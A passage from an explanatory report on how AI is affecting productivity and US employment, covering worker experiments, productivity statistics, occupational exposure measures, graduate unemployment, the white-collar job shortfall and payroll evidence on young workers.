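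Brand and Burnham conclude that even an AI with perfect scores would change how people do these jobs without fully automating them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what AI should do and checking the results. Scores have risen a lot since they wrote this in February 2026, but higher scores don't refute their argument, because it is about what the tests leave out.

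The tests can also understate how much labour AI saves, because they count an almost finished project as a complete failure. An employee might spend one hour correcting a nearly good floor plan instead of ten hours drawing one. An employer could reduce staff if AI saved enough hours across many jobs, even if it couldn't do any whole job. To measure those hours, researchers need to watch people work with AI.

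### Early experiments with workers

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. It raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, compared with agents who did not yet have it. New and less skilled agents gained far more, while the most experienced gained little speed and lost a little quality. A 15% gain would let the company serve the same number of customers with 13% fewer working hours.

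Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found a larger effect in a 2023 experiment on writing. They gave about 450 professionals short assignments such as press releases and reports, and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised quality by 18%, as judged by other professionals. But each assignment took about half an hour and came with all the information needed, so the result covers just the part of a writer's job that AI does best.

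In 2025, METR found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

The trial was small and its AI tools are now badly out of date, so it is no longer evidence that AI slows programmers. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, because many claims about AI productivity rely on people's own estimates of how much time they save. These developers misjudged AI's effect by almost 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

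### What studies found in 2026

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its effort to repeat the experiment on a larger scale. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

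The larger problem was that developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. If AI helped most on these tasks, the experiment would understate its benefit. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, but that its data were too weak to estimate it. As AI improves, it becomes harder to find programmers who will agree to work without it, so this kind of experiment may not be possible for much longer.

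METR also concluded in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, Newsroom America reports. Outsiders can't check this well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If the estimate is right, a large gain in speed can go together with rapid hiring, since Anthropic tripled its staff in a year.

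Other 2026 research suggests that people fill the time AI saves with more work. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computer use, found that people worked longer days after they began using AI. Their time in email and chat more than doubled, and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. These workers weren't chosen at random, and some may have turned to AI because they were already getting busier. Screen time also doesn't measure output.

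Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye saw a similar pattern during eight months at a technology company with about 200 employees. People worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. An employer in this position gets more output from the same staff, which could reduce future hiring but gives no immediate reason to dismiss anyone.

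Longer days also make productivity figures harder to interpret. An employee who produces 10% more by working 10% longer is no more productive per hour. If the extra hours are unpaid and unrecorded, the whole increase will look like the result of better technology to the employer, and perhaps in the official statistics too.

### Productivity in the whole economy

Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Financial Times in February 2026 that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, the last full year of data, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He argued that years of investment in AI were starting to raise productivity. One year is a short period for judging productivity, since the quarterly figures fluctuate and statisticians revise them long afterwards.

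In March 2026, economists at Goldman Sachs reported typical productivity gains of about 30% where companies had measured AI's effect on specific work such as customer support and programming. They found no meaningful relationship between AI use and productivity across the economy. Both findings can be true if those uses make up a small part of all work.

Only 9% of the American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey reported that AI had any effect on productivity. If AI caused all of the extra 1.3 points of growth in 2025, the firms of that 9% would each have needed a gain of about 14% that year, unless they were much larger than average. A few very large technology companies might have managed that, but it would be surprising for the whole group.

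Surveys of workers suggest a smaller contribution. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in late 2024 that people who used generative AI believed it saved them 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, which the researchers estimated could raise productivity by 1.1%. That is about half a percentage point a year over the two years between ChatGPT's release and the survey. Use has grown and the tools have improved since then, but people can badly misjudge the time they save, as the developers in METR's study did.

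The longer-term forecasts differ because economists put different numbers into much the same calculation. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, by about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work for which companies would find AI profitable, about 5%, by the share of that work's cost they would save, roughly 15%. If AI handled 20% of work and saved 30% of the cost of that work, the gain would be 6%. Given how fast models have improved since 2024, Acemoglu's 5% now looks too low, though nobody knows how much work companies will hand over to AI.

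### The Oxford Economics test

In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that if AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth should be speeding up, because output per worker rises when a company produces the same amount with fewer people. It said that, in general, productivity growth wasn't speeding up.

How much productivity rises depends on how many workers AI replaces. About 160 million people work in the United States. If AI took over the work of 5% of them (8 million people) and total output stayed the same, output per remaining worker would rise by 5.3%. Nothing on that scale has happened. The job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, through November, amount to 0.09% of employment. Even if AI had done all of that work, the effect on national productivity would be too small to detect.

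This test can therefore rule out mass replacement, but it can't settle smaller claims. If AI caused all of the extra 1.3 points of productivity growth in 2025 by doing work that people would otherwise have done, it did the work of about 2 million people. That figure is almost certainly too high, because productivity growth varies for many other reasons, but the national figures alone can't exclude it.

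The test still works if displaced workers find other jobs and the number of people at work doesn't fall. The economy then has what AI produces plus what those people produce in their new jobs, so output per worker still rises, though by less if the AI is expensive to run.

The test can miss job cuts made in anticipation of AI. If a company dismisses people before its AI is ready and then produces less, output per worker may not rise.

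Faster productivity growth doesn't prove that AI is replacing workers. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, as computers and the internet spread, American productivity grew by almost 3% a year, and unemployment fell to about 4% in 2000. Businesses produced more per hour and kept hiring because they could sell the extra output. Researchers therefore need data on employment and layoffs, as well as productivity, to distinguish replacement from a boom.

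Official productivity figures also leave out some of AI's benefits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. Most of that value isn't counted in economic output. This omission does little to weaken the test, because a person who gets free help with a letter from ChatGPT hasn't replaced an employee.

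### Why saved time may not reduce staff

Danish workers who used chatbots reported saving time, but their pay and working hours barely changed, perhaps because time saved on a task is hard to turn into fewer staff.

Someone usually has to review what AI produces, and that person often costs more than the one who used to produce it. Suppose a junior lawyer spent 10 hours drafting a contract and a senior lawyer spent 1 hour reviewing it. Now AI writes the draft, but the senior lawyer needs 3 hours to review it because the mistakes are harder to predict. Total time per contract has fallen from 11 hours to 3, but a senior lawyer with 30 hours a week for reviews can now approve only 10 contracts instead of 30. The firm needs fewer juniors, but it can't take on more work without more senior lawyers.

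Review time should fall as AI becomes more reliable. But a firm can't safely skip reviews just because most of the output is good, since it doesn't know in advance which pieces are bad. The amount of review needed also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A bad draft of an internal newsletter is a minor nuisance, while a wrong clause in a contract could cost more than the firm saved on drafting all year.

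Tasks that AI can't do often hold up the rest of the work. If an insurance claim needs a visit to a damaged house, writing the report in ten minutes instead of two hours doesn't make the visit any shorter. The saved hours may also be spread across people who can't do each other's jobs. If AI frees a fifth of the time of an accountant, a lawyer, a designer, a recruiter and a programmer, the company has saved the hours of one full-time job, but it can't dismiss the lawyer, because none of the other four can give legal advice. A call centre with 500 people doing similar work can cut staff much more easily, because the remaining agents can share the calls.

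Lower costs can also increase demand. The firm of 100 people described earlier needed no cuts once its output grew by 14%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work than other projects. This is evidence that AI creates some paid work, though both companies benefit from saying so. It doesn't show that freelancers gained overall, because clients who now use ChatGPT instead of hiring a writer may never post a project. Demand also grows more for some services than for others. A company may want far more software if it becomes cheaper, but it won't file more tax returns just because its accountant works faster.

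Companies also need time to reorganise. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy, as electricity was. The economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity at first, because many replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor. Large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. An office that uses AI to write reports but keeps the same reports and meetings is at a similar early stage.

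While companies reorganise, they spend staff time on new systems and training, which the statistics mostly treat as a cost rather than an investment. Measured productivity can therefore grow slowly at first and then speed up as the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It is a reasonable explanation for weak early results, but it can also be used to excuse disappointing figures for years. A company that says its savings are still to come should be able to name which work it is reorganising and when it expects that work to take fewer hours.

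AI may not take forty years. According to Stanford HAI, generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. It runs on computers that offices already have, and it can help with some of the reorganising. Still, using a chatbot is much easier than redesigning a department. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, who would have to approve such a redesign, and found that many hardly used AI themselves.

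## Employment across occupations exposed to AI

US national data don't show people in the occupations most exposed to AI losing their jobs faster than other workers, as would be expected if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. Unemployment in exposed occupations has hardly changed relative to other occupations, the mix of jobs is changing only slightly faster than in earlier decades, and the national unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026. The main evidence for replacement is a fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, which AI may partly explain. National statistics could easily miss the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs to AI.

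### Two ways to measure exposure

Most measures of exposure start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock had people and GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks.

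In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure called observed exposure, which is based partly on what people use Claude for. A task counts only if Eloundou and her co-authors rated it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A task gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. Massenkoff and McCrory then weight each task by the share of working time it takes.

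The two measures can give very different answers for the same occupation. Take a medical assistant whose working time divides as follows (the time shares, and the scores for the first two tasks, are invented):

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Use of Claude | Rated exposure | Observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing patients and taking blood | 50% | 0 | None | 0% | 0% |
| Writing letters and records | 30% | 1 | Helps a person | 30% | 15% |
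| Authorising drug refills | 20% | 1 | None | 20% | 0% |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 50% | 15% |

Eloundou and her co-authors gave the refill task the top score, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude perform it. The two still think the rating is correct in principle. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result could prevent AI from being used for a task it can do.

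In computer and mathematical jobs, AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed coverage is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data-entry workers have 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no observed exposure.

Observed AI use seems to be a better guide than exposure ratings to what AI has done so far, though the ratings seem better for judging what it might do later. But the ratings might also help identify hiring cuts that employers make in anticipation of AI, which usage data would not show.

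Usage data also come from one company's customers. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* points out that coding dominates conversations with Claude, partly because Claude has a reputation for doing it well. If a call centre uses a competitor's model, its work adds nothing to observed exposure. Brookings found little correlation between exposure ratings and Claude use, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory call the two highly correlated. Both descriptions can be fair, because the ratings are good at identifying work that people don't use AI for, with only 3% of Claude use falling on tasks rated 0, but much worse at identifying which feasible tasks people do use it for.

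A survey can avoid relying on one company's product. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of workers about their jobs and their use of AI. Exposure ratings explained some, but far from all, of the differences in AI use between occupations. The researchers also found that measures built from chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. A request for help with an email, for example, could come from a lawyer or a receptionist.

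In most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, according to Bick and colleagues. Any comparison between occupations therefore understates AI's effect where it is used. If AI reduces hiring by 10% at firms that employ 40% of an occupation's workers and has no effect at the others, hiring across the occupation falls by 4%.

Even a carefully measured high exposure score doesn't mean that jobs will be lost. Massenkoff and McCrory describe an earlier attempt to identify jobs that companies could move abroad, which classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

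### Unemployment in the most exposed occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% who had no observed exposure. Their data came from the Current Population Survey, the monthly government household survey that produces the official unemployment rate. After ChatGPT's release, unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

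The study estimates that its method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. A quarter of the American labour force is about 43 million people, so AI could have put some 400,000 of them out of work without the study detecting it. That is nearly three times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The study should, however, have clearly detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, and it found no sign of one.

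The comparison is also weak because the two groups are very different. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. During the pandemic, unemployment rose far more among the unexposed, who are more likely to work in person. Because the groups responded so differently to that shock, they may not have followed parallel trends even without AI.

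Unemployment figures are also poorly suited to detecting a hiring freeze. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so graduates who have never had a job aren't assigned to one. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also counted how often 22-to-25-year-olds started new jobs. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which this age group entered the most exposed occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level, a fall that was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The payroll records show much the same pattern in far more detail.

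The gap is larger in job advertisements, but it is unstable. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −40% in July 2026 and −29% in September. AI did not become less capable over that period, so something else must be moving the figure by several points a month.

AI might also reduce pay before it reduces employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's usage data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay.

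This is hard to accept because the decline was steepest among service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners showed no significant effect, even though exposed workers tend to be well paid. Low-paid workers had received unusually large raises in 2021 and 2022, when employers were short of staff, so a later return to normal pay growth could look like an effect of AI.

### Whether the mix of jobs is changing unusually fast

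The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at the whole labour market instead of comparing workers exposed to AI with others. If AI were eliminating entire categories of work, people would move into other occupations, and occupations' shares of employment would change faster than usual.

Yale measures this with the dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in occupations' shares of employment. Suppose an economy has three occupations with 50%, 30% and 20% of its workers, and the shares later become 45%, 33% and 22%. The changes are 5, 3 and 2 points, which add up to 10, so the index is 5. That means 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to turn the old mix into the new one. Halving the sum avoids counting each switch twice, once in the occupation that shrinks and once in the one that grows.

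An index of 5 is hard to interpret by itself because the mix of jobs is always changing. Yale compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after the arrival of the personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, and found that the mix had changed marginally faster this time. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling the difference "not a large" one and noting that it began before AI came into widespread use.

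Yale supplements the index with measures more directly related to AI. In February, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady. The unemployed weren't increasingly coming from exposed jobs, and people who had lost exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told her that if AI does cause big changes, they will appear in the mix of jobs and in how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed.

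The lab's update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The update found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations still hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival.

This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the index can't detect some of the changes that matter most. If AI reduced employment in every occupation by 10%, each occupation's share would stay the same and the index would be zero. The index also doesn't measure changes within an occupation. For example, a software company that replaces each junior programmer with a senior one still employs the same number of programmers.

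Small occupations barely affect the index. If an occupation with 0.2% of all workers lost half of them to other jobs, the index would rise by only 0.1. Writing for Brookings, Yale's researchers acknowledged that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove" but said it would clearly detect a burning house.

Comparing AI with the personal computer offers limited reassurance about jobs. Computers took decades to change office work, but they eventually eliminated most typists' jobs. If AI is changing the mix of jobs about as fast as computers did in their first three years, that pace is a poor guide to its effect after ten years.

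### Recent graduates in the summer of 2026

New graduates would probably be among the first to suffer if companies stopped hiring. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, worried that graduate unemployment could be the highest in years when the class of 2026 entered the workforce, even without a recession.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to test whether AI had affected employment among people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because so many people start looking for work at once. Since this rise happens every year, with or without AI, Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers rather than with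 other months.

Unemployment among young college graduates rose in June and began to decline in July and August, as usual, with no spike. It did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older college graduates or young people without degrees.

Each comparison can detect an effect that the other might miss. Older graduates do similar kinds of work to recent graduates, so if employers were cutting only junior positions, recent graduates should have done worse relative to them than they did. But that comparison would not detect harm that fell equally on graduates of all ages. Young people without degrees are a better comparison for that, because they are as inexperienced as recent graduates but mostly do work that AI affects less.

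Official figures generally count people as unemployed only if they have searched for work in the past four weeks. Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". This rate was nearly 2 percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

Fink's fear did not come true that summer, at least not clearly enough to appear in the survey. The study is weaker evidence that AI had no effect on graduates. If AI had already made it harder to find work in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those summers would understate the effect. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a café also counts as employed.

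*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, grouped graduates by major. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The two results could both be correct. If a fifth of graduates have highly exposed majors and their employment falls by 5 points while other graduates' employment stays the same, employment among all graduates falls by 1 point. A household survey with a limited number of 22-to-25-year-olds could easily miss a fall that small. Some of those without jobs may also have returned to studying, which would remove them from Fairlie and Wu's sample.

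Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was linked to how easily people in an occupation can work remotely. Occupations suited to remote work are mostly those whose work AI could speed up, so researchers may struggle to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI.

### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They calculated that the United States had 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if employment had kept to its 2005–19 trend. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that the researchers think the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off.

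White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. If white-collar jobs had grown at the same rate as the others, roughly 3.6%, there would now be almost 34 million of them. The shortfall of 1.5 million is the difference between that hypothetical level and actual white-collar employment, so it depends on the baseline.

| Baseline | White-collar jobs expected now | Shortfall |
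|---|---|---|
| No change since April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| 2005–19 trend | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Same growth as other jobs since April 2023 | 33.8 million | 1.9 million |

None of these baselines is an estimate of what would have happened without AI. April 2023 is a favourable starting point for showing a large fall, because companies had hired heavily after the pandemic. About three and a half years later, the trend line is 0.8 million jobs above the April 2023 level. If the trend rises by more than about 230,000 jobs a year, white-collar employment was above trend in April 2023, and some of the fall since then was only a return to normal.

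The 2005–19 trend is also a flawed baseline because the labour force was growing then, but it shrank by about 1 million in the year to November 2026. White-collar employers could have stayed on the old trend only by taking more workers from other employers.

The researchers say that AI may not explain the whole gap, and mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Still, the fall is real. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) notes that white-collar industries such as finance, information and professional services kept growing economically while losing jobs. Either AI or companies' discovery that they had hired too many people would produce that pattern.

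Entry-level job postings hint more directly at AI's involvement. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of all postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged across the economy. The difference is modest, and the average includes the hiring boom, but one would expect a difference in this direction if AI were taking over junior work.

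A shortfall of this size is consistent with Yale's finding of stability. If 1.5 million people who would have had white-collar jobs are working in other occupations instead, they make up about 0.9% of all employed Americans. That would add at most about 0.9 points to the dissimilarity index over several years, which would be easy to overlook among other changes in the mix of jobs.

### Low layoffs and a shrinking labour force

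Goldman Sachs's economists saw no wave of AI layoffs in 2026, but they have probably made the best-known case that the job losses are coming later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that they expect another year of little hiring or firing.

Goldman had nevertheless seen effects in a few industries. In August 2025 its economists reported that employment growth had fallen below trend in marketing consulting, graphic design, office administration and call centres. AI can do a lot of the work in these industries, but they employ too few people for the slowdown to affect the national figures much.

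In October 2026 the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 130,000 people a month, which might not look dramatic next to the 1.6 million American employers already lay off or discharge monthly.

Briggs expects AI to displace workers unevenly over time. He found that automation eliminates few jobs in a healthy economy and many more in a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, stable employment figures during an expansion are poor evidence about what will happen in the next recession.

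The latest official figures are certainly calm. They come from Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 4 December.

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Employed people | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

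Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over fell by half a percentage point in a year, and was well below the 3.8% rate for people who finished high school but didn't go to college. These numbers fit badly with the claim that AI is putting large numbers of office workers out of work.

The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank, even though slightly fewer people had jobs than a year earlier. Job losses can shrink the labour force if people give up looking for work, because they then no longer count as unemployed. There is little sign that this happened. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, and only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. An ageing population and lower immigration also reduce the labour force.

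The separate survey of employers found that payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quotes the economist Carl Weinberg calling the report "awesomely strong", because in his view most people who want to work already have jobs. Slow wage growth is a reason to doubt his view. Wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers would normally have to raise pay faster.

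AI is adding jobs to these totals and possibly removing others. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing, which gained 13,000 jobs in November and has gained 117,000 since December 2025. Employment in finance declined over roughly the same period and is now 129,000 below its May 2025 peak. A bank analyst who loses a job is unlikely to get one making semiconductors, but the two changes almost cancel out in the national total.

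### How job losses can hide in national data

Suppose AI eliminated 200,000 jobs in a year, all in one occupation that employs 1 million people. That occupation would lose a fifth of its jobs. If none of those workers found other work, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.12 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.2 points for a monthly change in the rate.

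A loss of 200,000 jobs a year would also be hard to detect in the payroll figures. It amounts to about 17,000 jobs a month, while the margin of error for the monthly change in payrolls is more than 100,000. In its December release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its September figure by 57,000. If employers made the whole reduction by hiring less, total hiring would fall by about 0.3%, from 5.4 million a month.

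New claims for unemployment benefit are a timely guide to layoffs, and in early November their four-week average was the lowest on record. They are almost useless for detecting a hiring freeze, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim.

Total employment in the exposed occupations can also hide differences between groups of workers. Smith (2026), in *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations*, found that men's employment had grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

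Looking at smaller groups would help, but the household survey's sample is too small to divide narrow age groups into five levels of exposure, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* explains. Payroll companies have records on millions of workers, enough for researchers to compare 23-year-old programmers with 45-year-old ones.

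## Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen relative to less exposed jobs. The gap is 19% in payroll records and about 13% in a similar calculation using the national household survey, though the survey estimate has a wide margin of error. The gap seems to come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. It is much less certain that AI is the cause, partly because gaps of similar size opened around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

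### How the payroll study works

The 19% comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which handles payroll for about one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). The study covers only full-time employees under 70 at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, or between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. Following a fixed set of firms avoids counting jobs as gained or lost when a firm joins or leaves ADP.

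ADP assigns more than 7,000 job titles to standard occupations. The researchers then give each occupation the exposure rating that Eloundou and her co-authors derived from its tasks, and divide the occupations into fifths by rating. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and dishwashers. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, software developers and receptionists, but also chief executives, so a high rating doesn't mean that an employer wants to do without the person.

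| Finding | Evidence from November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| No widespread job losses | Employment grew 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% overall |
| Young workers fell behind in exposed jobs | Down 11% in the two most exposed fifths, up 10% in the other three |
| The gap is widening | 15% in July 2025, 19% in June 2026 |
| Hiring fell, departures did not rise | Departure rates fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed |
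| The falls cluster where AI does the task | Young employment fell most where people hand whole tasks to Claude |
| Pay hardly reacted | Base pay followed similar paths in more and less exposed jobs |

In the study, employment of 35-to-49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, so employers weren't abandoning these occupations. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth fell 18 to 19 points behind the least exposed fifth, depending on the sample, but among 26-to-30-year-olds it fell only 5 to 7 points behind. Any explanation of the gap has to account for why it affected people in their early twenties but not people in their forties doing similar work.

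Employment fell more among young women than among young men, since more women work in the exposed jobs that are shrinking. In the West, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 21%, compared with about 7% in the South. The fall was about 19% in the states where people use Claude most. This suggests a possible link with AI use, but those states may also have more technology firms, which had other reasons to cut hiring.

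### What the 19% means

In November 2022, about 57% of the workers aged 22 to 25 at the firms in the study were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations.

| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths | 570 | 507 | 627 |
| Other three fifths | 430 | 473 | 473 |
| All | 1,000 | 980 | 1,100 |

The number of jobs in exposed occupations is 120, or 19%, below the 627 it would otherwise have reached. But the total number of young people at work fell by only 20, or 2%.

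Most of the 507 people are younger workers who got their jobs after the original 570 were counted. If ages were spread evenly, about nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026 and left the group. The drop from 570 to 507 therefore shows mainly that fewer members of the next cohort found work in exposed occupations, which could happen without anybody losing a job.

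The last column is calculated as if exposed jobs would have grown as fast as cleaning and plumbing, so it isn't an estimate of what would have happened without AI. It can also count the same people twice. In the extreme case, all 43 extra workers in the less exposed jobs would have taken exposed jobs if employers had offered them. The exposed jobs would then have had 550 young workers instead of 507, a difference of 8%, and total employment of young workers would have been no higher.

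### From 13% to 19%

The study's headline figure has risen with each version, but the method behind it has changed.

| Version | Data through | Headline figure | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13%, within firms | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16%, within firms | |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19%, simple gap | 19% |

On the same measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19%. The figures of 13%, 16% and 19% are not all on the same measure, so comparing them makes the gap appear to have grown by almost half in a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks later changes on its *Canaries Dashboard*, which it updates every month.

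The first two headlines came from comparing more and less exposed jobs at the same employer in the same month. Suppose a retailer's sales drop, and it cuts young staff by 15% in its offices and 10% in its warehouses. Comparing its offices with a thriving builder's sites would make the effect of the whole retail slump look like an effect of AI exposure. Comparing jobs within the retailer leaves only the 5-point difference between offices and warehouses. This method removes anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as lost customers or costlier loans. It can also remove part of AI's effect, for example if a call centre loses contracts to chatbots and stops hiring for every kind of job.

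The within-firm estimate for the most exposed fifth of occupations has become weaker. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that young employment in this group had fallen by 11.7 log points (close to a percentage when the change is small) relative to the least exposed fifth. Applying the same rules for including firms to the 2026 data gives a fall of 5.3, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the second most exposed fifth, the estimated fall grew from 10.5 to 12.8. Looser rules, which admit more small firms, give statistically significant falls of 6.8 for the most exposed fifth and 11.3 for the second.

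The simple gap widened, but the within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs roughly halved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues connect this to their improved matching of job titles to occupations. A good part of the 19% therefore seems to come from differences between employers. Youth employment did worse at firms with many young people in exposed jobs than at firms with few, which could have several causes besides AI.

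The size of the fall also depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles. About 30% of the records have none, so they use the same worker's earlier or later occupation where they can. With this method, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth is 12% below its November 2022 level, and without it, 8% below. They conclude that the choice doesn't drive their findings. Employment falls either way, but the fall is a third smaller without the method.

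Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how far the results apply beyond ADP's customers. They have also tested rival explanations, and in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) they judge higher interest rates a poor fit for the fall in entry-level hiring.

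### Less hiring and steady pay

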